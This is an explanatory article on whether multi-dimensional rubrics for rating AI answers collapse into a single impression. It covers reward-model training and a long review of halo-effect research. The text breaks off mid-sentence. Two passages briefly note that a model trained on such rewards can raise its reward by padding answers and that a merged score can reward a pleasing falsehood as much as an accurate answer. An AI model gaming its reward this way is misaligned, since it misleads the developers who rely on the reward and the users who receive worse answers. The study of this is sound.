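# Do multi-dimensional preference rubrics collapse into a single general impression?

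## What is a preference rubric, and what would it mean for one to collapse?

A preference rubric is a written scheme for judging an AI system's answers. It names the qualities a rater should score, called *dimensions*, such as correctness or clarity, and defines each score. A simpler method is to give an *overall score*, which is either one number for the whole answer or a verdict that one answer is better than another. AI developers use both methods to compare and train language models, the systems behind chatbots.

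The definitions can be quite exact. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked people to score correctness from 0 to 4. An answer gets a 4 if it is accurate, leaves out nothing necessary and does the whole task. It gets a 2 if it mixes right and wrong information but more or less fits the request, and a 0 if it is entirely wrong.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric uses small yes-or-no checks, such as whether an answer lists exactly five items. The survey's definition of a rubric also requires the criteria to be mutually independent, but designing them that way doesn't guarantee that the scores will be independent when someone applies the rubric.

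### How ratings become rewards

The standard method for training on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Next, they collect people's preferences among its answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers to requests. Finally, they have the first model write many answers and adjust it towards the ones that score highly. People judge only a sample of answers and the reward model scores all the later ones, so anything the raters didn't record is also missing from the training.

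Most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same request, i and j, and picks one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)),

where r_i and r_j are the reward model's scores. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Training shifts the scores until the answers that raters picked have high probabilities of winning. The rater's reasons never enter the formula: one person may have picked an answer for its accuracy and another for its length, and both choices reach the reward model as the same kind of signal.

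Ratings on several dimensions allow a different design. Wang and colleagues gave the HelpSteer2 reward model five outputs, one per dimension, and trained each to predict people's ratings on that dimension.

The rater can be an *AI judge*, a language model that a developer prompts to rate or compare answers in place of a human. Since about late 2024, developers have increasingly used AI judges with rubrics during training, mostly for tasks where no program can check the answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum, multiplying the score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adding the results.

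HelpSteer2 is a typical human-rated dataset. It contains 21,362 answers, two to each request, and at least three people scored each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity means how sophisticated the language is, and verbosity means how wordy it is, so a higher score on either is not automatically better. The guidelines describe helpfulness as the overall quality rating, so one of the five dimensions is an overall score, listed alongside the qualities it is supposed to combine.

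*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is the AI-rated counterpart. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 256,000 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Here, truthfulness means getting the facts right, and honesty means admitting uncertainty where appropriate. Researchers still build on the dataset, including in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which takes its prompts for both writing and rating answers from it.

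### Why ask for several scores

Part of the case for several dimensions began as a concern about length. In *HelpSteer*, the forerunner of HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) worried that a model trained only on preferences would come to treat long answers as good ones. Longer answers often do contain more useful material, but a model that learns this association can increase its reward by padding. *HelpSteer* therefore scores verbosity separately. Having to predict verbosity and helpfulness as separate outputs puts at least some pressure on a reward model to distinguish them.

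The plainest reason to keep scores separate is diagnosis, since a developer can't tell from an overall score of 2 whether the answer was wrong, muddled or incomplete. Separate scores also let developers steer a model. In a method called SteerLM, developers attach the scores to each answer during training and then request particular scores when they use the model. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues requested a 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but only a 2 on complexity and verbosity, because they had found that this gave better answers than requesting a 4 on everything. A model trained on only one score per answer can't be steered this way. Different users could also weight the same ratings differently, so a legal publisher and a children's tutor could both use them without paying for new ones.

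Cui and colleagues had a more practical motive. They expected four narrow questions to be less ambiguous for the rater than one broad question, and they have some evidence that the split helps. Their reward model, trained partly on the average of the four scores, matched human preferences 71.0% of the time across four test sets. A version that used GPT-4's overall scores in place of that average matched them 69.9% of the time, and most of the difference came from a single test set.

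This result is weak evidence, because a gain of this size could appear even if all four dimensions measured the same thing. GPT-4 saw four answers side by side when it gave the separate scores but only one at a time when it gave the overall score, and the researchers offer this difference as a possible explanation for the gain. Also, the average of four readings of the same quantity is usually steadier than a single reading.

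### Same averages, no profiles

Most of these benefits depend on the columns of scores differing from one another. Suppose a rater scores five answers from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, with a higher score always better. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answer | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Concision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4.00 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.00 |
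| C | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.25 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.75 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |

A second rater fills in the same form like this:

| Answer | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity | Concision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.75 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

The two raters' averages are identical, but only the first table shows what is wrong with B and C. B is very well written but gets much of its content wrong, while C is sound but leaves most of the question unanswered. The second table shows only that both answers are middling, even though a developer would fix their problems in quite different ways.

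The weights also stop mattering. In the first table, a developer who cares only about correctness would rank the answers A, C, E, B, D, and one who cares only about clarity would rank them B, C, A, D, E. In the second table, the order is A, C, B, D, E under any nonnegative weights, though extreme weights can produce ties. The rater therefore does four times the work but produces only one ranking.

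*Correlation* is the usual measure of how closely two columns move together. It is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion, near 0 when a high score in one column doesn't help predict the score in the other, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. Every pair of columns has a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1 in the first table and above 0.75 in the second. When many columns rise and fall together, as in the second table, a single underlying quantity can account for most of what they share. Statisticians call this quantity a *general factor*. The average of the second table's columns would be almost as informative as the full table.

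Real tables can look like the second one. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) had three AI judges grade university coursework on coverage and accuracy, on justification and reasoning, and on terminology and clarity. Those sub-scores correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.99. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel scored ten commercial products on nine dimensions, and eight of the nine correlated with the total at 0.93 or more. The paper concludes that the rubric measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine".

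### Three problems with one name

People call all of this collapse, but the word covers three different situations, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

The easiest to spot happens after the ratings are in. The raters keep the dimensions apart, and then a formula or a reward model merges them. Cui and colleagues simply averaged their four scores before training the reward model. Wang and colleagues kept five outputs but, for two of their three training methods, turned them into a single "goodness" score:

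0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

They chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on a standard benchmark. An answer that scores 4 on helpfulness, 1 on correctness and 4 on coherence has a goodness of 5.2. An answer that scores 1, 4 and 3 on the same attributes also gets 5.2. Helpfulness and correctness rarely differ this much in HelpSteer2, but when they do, the model in training would get the same reward for a pleasing falsehood as for an accurate answer of little use. Complexity and verbosity have no weight in the formula.

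In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) likewise object that different patterns of passed and failed checks on a checklist can add up to the same reward. They replace the sum with a statistical model that treats the whole pattern as evidence of the answer's quality. The model still produces one number and assumes that all the criteria measure the same underlying quality, so it is a better way of merging scores in cases where merging makes sense. The formula or the training method needs repair here. Better raters would not help, because the ratings already contain the information.

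Scores can also be correlated because the qualities themselves go together in the answers, which is called *true covariation*. A capable model tends to write answers that are accurate, clear and complete, and a weak one tends to fail at all three, so even a flawless rater would give correlated scores. UltraFeedback's design makes some of this likely, because its answers come from 17 models of very different ability. The GPT models had the best average on all four dimensions, though Meta's Llama 2 chat models did better on honesty than on the rest. A rubric's definitions can also create overlap. Correctness in HelpSteer2 includes completeness, and an answer that is accurate, complete and does the whole task will rarely be unhelpful.

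Paying for more careful raters would be a waste in this case too. A developer who wants separate scores has to either add answers that are good in one respect and bad in another, such as fluent answers with false facts, or rewrite the definitions of the qualities. Using a single score is also reasonable, because for the answers in the sample it captures nearly all the information in the separate scores. The risk is that training pushes a model towards answers unlike those in the sample, and the qualities may no longer go together in these new answers.

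The remaining possibility is that the match comes from the rater. Someone who likes an answer, or notices one striking thing about it, scores it higher on every line of the form. This is *halo*, the part of the agreement between one rater's scores that comes from the rater's impression and not from the answer. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, in a study of how army officers rated their men. Adding fluent but false answers to the sample won't remove it, since a rater impressed by the fluency will score the facts too high as well. Changing the weights won't remove it either, as the second invented table shows.

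Changing the rating procedure can help. The panel study recommends asking for separate evidence on each dimension, and scoring the dimensions in separate sessions or with specialist sub-panels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly gives its AI judge one criterion at a time in its main runs, citing halo as the reason.

Halo and true covariation look the same in a table of scores. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* attributes its matching columns to halo, arguing that distinct capabilities should not vary so closely together across such different products. That may be right, but a vendor with strong engineers could well be ahead on most of the nine dimensions, and ten products are a very small sample for deciding between these explanations. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring by people and AI judges,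 is more cautious and does not accept raw correlation between dimensions as evidence of halo on its own. It attributes most of that correlation to abilities that really do go together in the writers.

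## What did research on human appraisal find about halo?

Psychologists were debating whether a rating form with many items records many judgements or one long before people began rating chatbots. The debate lasted most of a century and drew on studies of officers scoring soldiers, managers scoring employees and teachers marking essays.

### Too high and too even

Thorndike's 1920 paper, *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, used US Army ratings of men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives the figures for one rater who judged 137 aviation cadets. This rater's intelligence scores correlated at 0.64 with character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique.

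Thorndike objected that correlations like these were "too high and too even". Strong, well-built cadets may have been a little cleverer than the rest, but 0.51 is a high correlation between physique and intelligence. The evenness is a better sign of halo, because intelligence should be more closely related to leadership than to physique. A rater who judged each quality separately should produce one fairly high correlation and one low one, but this rater's scores for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. Three other raters' correlations for physique were lower but nearly as even, averaging 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character.

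Eight raters also scored the same men on flying and on general ability as officers. Those two scores correlated at 0.67 on average, although flying is a highly specialised skill.

Thorndike explained that a rater thinks of a man as rather good or rather poor and lets that feeling influence every score. He wrote that raters are "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities" (quoted in CiteOriginal's *Quoted Definition*). He called the error "constant" in his title because it pushes all the scores the same way, whereas random errors cancel out as readings accumulate. Adding items to the form therefore doesn't help, because the same opinion influences each new score. Adding raters might help, since two officers seldom hold quite the same opinion of a man. Harold Rugg, who studied similar Army ratings, came to that view in 1922. According to Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980),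 he blamed the inadequacy of a single rater on general attitudes towards colleagues and subordinates, and recommended averaging several people's judgements.

Saying that ratings correlate too highly assumes that one knows how highly they should correlate, and one can't learn that from the ratings alone.

### One lecturer, two manners

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, argued that correlations could not show that halo exists. In one of their examples, a college football player likes hearty men and admires brawn, while a drama student likes witty men and admires a lean, ascetic look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each student's ratings of men's likeability and good looks will correlate, though neither student has let one judgement affect the other.

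They also thought that people used "halo" for two effects of very different strength. In the weaker one, a rater who likes someone guesses favourably about qualities they don't know. In the stronger one, liking someone changes how the rater judges qualities they can observe directly. Most earlier experiments could show only the weaker effect, because they gave people a photograph and asked about personality. Both effects could influence someone rating an AI answer, who might guess at facts they have no time to check and misjudge the clarity of prose they have just read.

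Nisbett and Wilson tested for the stronger effect by filming two interviews with the same man, a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. He answered the same questions in both. In one he was warm, and said he enjoyed class discussion and students seemed to like his paper assignments. In the other he was cold, and said he allowed little discussion and set weekly multiple-choice quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one version, about seven minutes long, then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

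The difference in manner affected liking as intended, with average ratings of 5.48 on the eight-point scale for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. The other ratings differed in the same direction. A substantial majority of viewers of the warm version found his appearance appealing, while a substantial majority of viewers of the cold version found it irritating. The results for his mannerisms were similar. Viewers of the warm version split about evenly over his accent, while the overwhelming majority of viewers of the cold version found it irritating.

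To check whether he had simply smiled more when playing the warm part, the researchers showed both tapes without sound to 34 other students, who scored his appearance and mannerisms almost identically. So the difference came from what he said and how he said it. These students couldn't hear whether he also softened his accent, so the accent result is a little less secure than the other two.

The students did not notice any of this. The researchers asked 34 of the original viewers whether their liking for the man had affected their other scores, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected their liking. Those who had seen the cold version said that these things had made them like him less. The experiment showed influence in the opposite direction, though Nisbett and Wilson allow that these students may have been partly right if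 his looks and accent were already unattractive. In conversation afterwards most students stuck to their denials, some heatedly. Telling raters to judge each quality on its own merits is therefore unlikely to do much by itself, because these students believed they were already doing so.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1974 experiment by David Landy and Harold Sigall that is closer to judging text than rating a lecturer is. Male students graded an essay on a scale from 1 to 9, with a photograph of its supposed author attached. A good essay averaged 6.7 with a photograph of an attractive woman and 5.9 with one of an unattractive woman. For a poor essay, the gap was wider, at 5.2 against 2.7. The graders had the whole essay and needed nothing else to judge it. The experiment doesn't strictly test halo as Thorndike described it, because the researchers varied the supposed author's looks, not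 the graders' overall opinion of her.

### Three accounts of what the rater does

In 1990, Sebastiano Fisicaro and Charles Lance separated three processes that could each make a rater's scores on different criteria agree too closely. Eckes and Jin (2022) describe them with examples from language exams. An examiner may form a general impression of a candidate, perhaps from appearance or age, that directly affects every score. One conspicuous feature, such as legible handwriting or a strong voice, may dominate the examiner's view of everything else. Or the examiner may fail to tell the criteria apart and count the same evidence under several of them.

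A little notation shows how these differ. Let q_k be the true quality of an answer on dimension k, and r_k the score that the rater gives it. In simplified form, leaving out random error, the general-impression account is

r_k = a·q_k + b·G,

where G is the rater's opinion of the whole answer, and a and b are the weights on the evidence and on the opinion. The salient-dimension account replaces G with the score on one particular dimension, s:

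r_k = a·q_k + b·r_s, for every k other than s.

In the account based on poor discrimination there is no opinion in the formula at all. The true qualities of other dimensions leak straight into the score:

r_k = a·q_k + c·q_j + …,

with one extra term for each dimension j that the rater confuses with k.

All three produce columns of scores that rise and fall together. They part company when somebody changes a single quality and leaves the rest alone. Suppose an editor corrects the spelling in an essay and touches nothing else:

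| Account | What happens to the scores for other qualities |
|---|---|
| General impression | All of them rise, by however much the better spelling improves the rater's opinion of the essay |
| Salient dimension | All of them rise if spelling is the feature that dominates; otherwise none of them move |
| Poor discrimination | Only the scores that the rater confuses with spelling rise, such as punctuation |

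The remedies also differ. Sharper definitions should help a rater who confuses two criteria, but should do little for one who understands both and lets a liking for the essay affect the scores.

Lance and two colleagues tested the three accounts of halo in 1994 and found that the general impression explained the ratings best. Suspecting that this result might depend on the circumstances, Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994) followed up in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models* with rating conditions designed to favour each kind of halo. General-impression halo appeared even in the conditions meant to produce the other two kinds. The researchers concluded that halo is a single phenomenon and proposed defining it as the influence of a general impression on specific scores.

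That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the result. The other two processes could still operate alongside a general impression that persists in every condition, and research on school essays gives some reason to think they do.

If the general-impression account is right, the size of the halo error should also not depend on whether the qualities really go together, because the rater's overall opinion affects every rating either way. *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) tested this and found no relationship between halo error and true covariation, which the older literature calls "true halo". This held for both individual raters and groups. The result supports the view that adding answers of uneven quality won't make raters less prone to halo.

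### How much of a job rating belongs to the rater

Laboratory studies can show that halo occurs, but not how much it matters in ordinary use. The largest body of evidence on that question comes from job appraisals, where a manager typically scores an employee on qualities such as productivity, cooperation and reliability. These scores nearly always correlate positively. Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, took this as a sign of a general factor, though they acknowledged that researchers did not agree on what it was or where it came from. They were sure that halo in individual raters could not fully explain it.

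Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, estimated the size of halo using correlations published over 90 years. They compared scores from one rater with scores from two. If one supervisor scores an employee's productivity and another scores the same employee's cooperation, an opinion that only one of them holds can't make the two scores agree. Halo inflated the correlations between dimensions by 33% when one supervisor gave all the scores, and by 63% when one co-worker did. But after the researchers removed halo and three other sources of measurement error, a general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance, which means that people who are good at one part of a job do tend to be good at the others.

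A 2000 study by Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff seems at first to contradict this. It used two datasets, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Each manager received scores on three dimensions from two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. The idiosyncratic rater effect, which is the extent to which all of one rater's scores move together but not with other raters' scores, accounted for 62% of the variance in one dataset and 53% in the other. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* reports that the person being rated accounted for only 21% to 25%.

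The two studies report percentages of different totals. Scullen and colleagues broke down the variance in raw scores, each given by one person on one form, and found that most of it came from the rater. Viswesvaran and colleagues first removed the rater's share and measurement error, then analyzed the structure of what was left. Their general factor falls to 27.4% when calculated from uncorrected correlations between raters, which is close to Scullen's figure for the person rated.

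Jackson and colleagues found much the same in supervisors' ratings of two samples, with 392 and 342 employees. General effects explained more than 27% of the variance, effects related to the rater more than 49%, and the dimensions themselves between 1% and 11%. A score for cooperation, for example, depended most on the supervisor, less on how good the employee was overall, and very little on cooperation in particular.

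The rater's share includes more than halo. A manager who is strict with everyone also gives scores that move together and differ from other raters' scores, and the idiosyncratic effect includes this strictness. Some of the rater's share may even be accurate, because a boss and a subordinate see the same manager in different meetings, and the manager may behave differently in them. This explanation is weaker for AI answers, because every rater reads the same text. Raters can also look at the text while they score it, whereas an appraisal covers months of work that they only partly remember. Both differences suggest that the rater's share should be smaller for AI answers than for jobs, but we can't tell from them how much smaller.

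### The case against halo measures

By the time these figures appeared, many psychologists had stopped treating correlated scores as a fault. The change began with William Cooper's review *Ubiquitous Halo* (1981). Researchers had often treated the whole correlation between a rater's scores as error, but Cooper separated true covariation between the qualities being rated from an illusory part. If some of the correlation is real, a training course that lowers it could remove accurate information along with the error.

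Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, divided the traditional view of halo into four claims: that it is common; that it is a rater's error, with true and illusory parts; that it inflates correlations because an overall evaluation influences specific judgements; and that it is harmful and should be removed. They argued from the research that each claim was wrong or at least problematic. They proposed that applied researchers stop using halo measures as outcomes, because nobody could separate the true part from the illusory part and the consequences of the error were often unclear.

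Researchers measured halo in different ways, such as the average correlation between dimensions or the spread of one rater's scores for a single person. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found that these measures were only weakly related to one another and unrelated to measures of rating accuracy. A laboratory study, *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations*, similarly concluded that measures of rater "error" do not always indicate inaccuracy, and that researchers need to know how strongly the qualities were actually correlated.

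It may seem odd that a rater could show a lot of halo and still be accurate, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that four qualities each have a variance of 1 and correlate with one another at 0.7. The rater gets only a blurred view of each, with an error variance of 0.5. A conscientious rater scores each quality on its own evidence and has an average squared error of 0.5. A lazier one averages the four blurred views and writes the result in all four boxes. The squared error is then

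(3/4) × (1 − 0.7) + 0.5/4 = 0.35.

The lazy form is a complete collapse, with four identical columns, but it is more accurate than the conscientious rater's form. Averaging cancels much of the rating error, and the differences it ignores are small. If the qualities correlate at only 0.1, copying the average gives an error of 0.80, and the conscientious rater is much more accurate. In general, copying the average is more accurate whenever 1 minus the true correlation is smaller than the error variance.

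This is a decent defence of halo when ratings are used for promotions or pay, but a much worse one when a rubric is meant for diagnosis, even if the average error is small. Balzer and Sulsky's finding is therefore a reason not to use halo measures to judge accuracy in general, but identical columns in a rubric are still uninformative.

Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, found evidence against the revised view. If much of the observed correlation is true, observed correlations should rise and fall with the true ones. Murphy and Reynolds showed people sets of videotaped performances in which the true correlations between qualities varied widely. The correlations in the ratings varied little, and differed reliably only between sets whose true correlations were extremely different. Raters exaggerated the correlation when the qualities were nearly unrelated,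 but not when the true correlation was higher.

This finding contradicts the older belief that raters always overstate how closely qualities go together. It also means that a high correlation between scores is poor evidence that the qualities themselves are highly correlated, since raters would have produced a similar correlation either way.

Some studies found "negative halo", in which the scores correlate less than the true qualities do. Lance, Fisicaro and LaPointe (1990), in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, reanalysed data from two of these studies, including Murphy and Reynolds's, and argued that they could still contain ordinary positive halo. Careless or noisy scoring weakens correlations, which can mask the increase from halo. If the true correlation is 0.8 and random error makes up half the variance of each score, the scores of a rater with no halo will correlate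 at only 0.4. Halo could raise that to 0.6, but a researcher who compares 0.6 with 0.8 will report negative halo. Researchers therefore need to know how noisy the scores are before they can conclude from a modest correlation that raters kept the dimensions apart.

Screening out the raters most prone to halo has limited use for a developer, because halo doesn't seem to be a fixed habit like strictness. In *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, Murphy and Anhalt (1992) had people rate repeatedly and found that a rater's halo on one occasion hardly predicted it on the next. The stability was about 0.20 when the behaviour being rated changed and 0.18 when the people being rated changed as well. It was moderate only when both stayed the same. Halo seems to depend on how a particular rater reacts to a particular performance, so the performance may matter as much as the rater.

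### Spelling, vocabulary and the marks for content

Research on school writing now examines which features matter, and pupils' essays are about the closest thing in this literature to AI answers. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) gave 200 trainee primary teachers short stories that sixth-graders had written in English, a foreign language for the pupils. Each trainee marked four stories, drawn at random from 34, on nine criteria. Two highly trained experts had already marked the same stories on the same scales, and the researchers treated the experts' marks as the true quality of each text.

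They then estimated how well each expert mark predicted the trainees' marks, with the other eight expert marks held constant. Ideally, only the experts' mark for punctuation should predict a trainee's mark for punctuation. If the experts' mark for vocabulary also predicts it, that counts as halo. In the table below, a value of 0.20 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the experts' mark for the quality named at the top goes with a rise of 0.20 standard deviations in the trainees' mark. An asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish from chance.

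| Trainees' mark for | That quality itself | Vocabulary | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative effect | 0.01* | 0.14* | 0.14 |
| Level of detail | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Coherence | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12* |
| Cohesion | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Complexity of grammar | 0.16* | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Correctness of grammar | 0.10* | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Vocabulary | 0.40 | – | 0.28 |
| Spelling | 0.39 | 0.26 | – |
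| Punctuation | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Vocabulary and spelling affected the trainees' marks on nearly every criterion, and punctuation had a weaker effect on four criteria besides its own. The quality of the grammar had no detectable effect on marks for grammatical correctness once the other qualities were controlled for. The trainees were in effect marking spelling, vocabulary, cohesion and punctuation instead. Yet their marks for grammatical correctness still correlated with the experts' at 0.50. Pupils who spell well also tend to write better grammar, so a rater can agree with an expert about grammar while paying hardly any attention to it. Anyone who checks a rubric by comparing each dimension separately with an expert's scores can be misled in the same way.

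The pattern doesn't fit a pure general impression very neatly, because an overall opinion should affect all the criteria about equally. Here, vocabulary had its largest effect on grammatical complexity, at 0.32, and effects of only about 0.15 on coherence and communicative effect. Spelling likewise affected the marks for vocabulary and grammar more than those for detail. Part of this looks like raters struggling to tell overlapping criteria apart. Trüb and colleagues also suspect this, noting that grammar in English often depends on the choice of words, so the two may be hard to mark separately.

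Several features of the study could make halo look larger than it would be among experienced raters. Most of the trainees (77%) had never assessed an English text before. All of them gave each story an overall mark before seeing the nine criteria, which may have fixed their impression of it. The experts' marks were also not perfectly reliable. When a measure of grammar is noisy, some of the effect of real grammar appears as an effect of correlated qualities, such as vocabulary, and the calculation counts that as halo. The 772 judgements also covered only 34 stories.

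Experiments that alter the texts avoid the problem of noisy expert marks. Researchers take an essay, change one quality, such as the spelling, and compare the two versions' marks for the qualities they left alone. Trüb and colleagues review several of these experiments with older learners of English. Better vocabulary raised the marks for grammar and for the introduction and conclusion. Better organisation raised the marks for every other criterion, including spelling, and had a stronger effect in weak essays. Better spelling raised the marks for five other criteria, including vocabulary and the support for arguments, but not for the introduction and conclusion. These studies use few texts, so it is hard to know whether the effects would be as large in others, but the higher marks can't be due to real improvements in the other qualities, because the researchers didn't change them.

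A 2010 experiment by Ali Reza Rezaei and Michael Lovorn is the closest to the rating of AI answers. Raters marked two graduate-level texts. One had good grammar and spelling but did not cover the required content, while the other covered it but had poor grammar and spelling. Even when they had a rubric, raters gave the polished text high marks for content and the unpolished one low marks.

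## How can one tell a shared impression from qualities that really go together?

Experiments that alter one quality of a text can show halo directly, but most ratings are of unaltered answers. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt doubted that anyone could separate true from illusory correlation in such data. They were right about data in which only one rater has scored each answer, but with two or more raters, simple subtraction can partly separate the two.

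### Four parts of a score

Suppose that a rater's score for an answer on one dimension is a sum of four parts:

score = g + s + h + e.

General quality, g, makes an answer better or worse on every dimension. Specific quality, s, is how much better or worse the answer is on a given dimension than g alone would suggest. The rater's impression, h, is how much a rater raises or lowers all of an answer's scores because they like it more or less than it deserves. Random error, e, varies from score to score. True covariation comes from g, and halo comes from h.

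If the four parts are unrelated to one another, their variances add up to the variance of the score. Setting the total to 1 keeps the arithmetic easy, because the correlation between two scores is then just the variance of the parts they share. Here are two invented cases:

| | General quality g | Specific quality s | Impression h | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halo | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
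| Strong halo | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

One rater's scores for the correctness and clarity of an answer both contain g and h, so their correlation is 0.7 + 0 = 0.7 without halo and 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 with strong halo. Every other pair of dimensions also correlates at 0.7, so the two correlation tables are identical. No analysis of the tables can show which case produced them, however many answers are scored.

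A second rater does help, because this person sees the same answer but has a different impression of it:

| Pair of scores | Shared parts | No halo | Strong halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater, different dimensions | g + h | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Same rater, same dimension scored twice | g + s + h | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two raters, same dimension | g + s | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Two raters, different dimensions | g | 0.7 | 0.2 |

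The parts can now be found by subtraction. In the strong-halo case, different dimensions correlate at 0.7 within a rater and 0.2 between raters, and the difference of 0.5 is h. Between raters, the same dimension correlates at 0.3 and different dimensions at 0.2, and the difference of 0.1 is s. Viswesvaran and colleagues also compared correlations within one rater and between two to estimate halo in job ratings. The method works for AI answers too if several people scored each answer, as in HelpSteer2, and their individual scores are available.

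The table also shows why asking raters to repeat their ratings is a poor check for halo. Both raters reproduce their own scores with a correlation of 0.8, even though halo accounts for half the variance in one rater's scores.

Differences in strictness between raters can still look like halo when researchers combine several raters' scores. Subtracting each rater's average before combining the scores prevents this, as long as the raters saw answers of similar quality.

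### Campbell and Fiske's design

Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed comparing within and between sources in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They argued that any score reflects both the quality it is meant to measure and the method of measuring it, and gave halo as the earliest known example. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure several traits by several methods and correlate all the scores with one another. In a rating study, each rater can count as a method.

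Campbell and Fiske set four requirements, which are easy to translate into the variance model:

| Requirement | In the model |
|---|---|
| Two methods agree on the same trait | g + s is well above 0 |
| They agree better on the same trait than on different traits | s is above 0 |
| Two methods agree better on one trait than one method does across different traits | s is larger than h |
| The traits show the same pattern of correlations whichever method is used | No single number in the model; closely related traits should look closely related to every rater |

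Meeting the last three requirements is evidence of *discriminant validity*, meaning that scores intended to measure different things do measure different things. Both invented cases meet the requirement that s be above 0. Only the no-halo case has an s larger than h, and the difference is small (0.8 to 0.7).

Real ratings seldom passed this comparison of s with h. Campbell and Fiske's data included a study by Mayo of 166 people, whose peers rated them on intelligence and effort. Objective measures of the two qualities correlated at only 0.10, but the peers' ratings of them correlated at 0.66. The ratings correlated with the matching objective measures at 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort. But the ratings of *intelligence* correlated just as strongly, at 0.46, with the objective measure of *effort*.

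The best data they could find came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists who rated themselves and their teammates on 22 traits after living together for six days. No trait passed the comparison consistently. But for 17 of the 22, self-ratings and teammates' ratings of the same trait agreed more closely than their ratings of different traits generally did, and the difference was too large to be explained by chance. The raters' habits strongly affected the ratings, but the ratings still contained information about the separate traits.

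Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that raw correlations mix true relationships with measurement error. They recommend asking several questions for each combination of trait and method, so that a model can remove the error before anyone compares the correlations. A more ambitious approach, the textbook ideal, is to estimate a factor for every trait and every method at once, but the calculation often fails to converge or returns impossible results such as negative variances, even on simulated data built to suit it.

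Marsh and colleagues also object to treating the method as mere noise. Two raters may differ because one knows more medicine, or because they want different things from an answer. In the model, such a difference would be part of h if it affected all the scores, but a developer who wants to serve both kinds of user might not call it an error.

### Impressions that raters share

Subtraction detects only the impressions that raters don't share. Suppose every rater is impressed by confident prose, and this impression accounts for 0.5 of the variance while g accounts for 0.2. The impression affects both raters' scores for the same answer, so different dimensions correlate at 0.7 between raters as well as within them. All four correlations match the no-halo case. The estimate of g from subtraction therefore includes any impression the raters share, which makes it an upper limit on general quality.

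Campbell and Fiske found the same difficulty in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. A general factor accounted for an estimated 61% of the systematic variance. This factor might have reflected real competence gained in workshops, or just the multiple-choice format that both kinds of question shared. They called it "uninterpretable" without methods that differed more and traits that were more independent.

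AI judges make this more than a theoretical worry, because developers train them on similar text in similar ways. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five AI judges with three people on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Their average correlations were:

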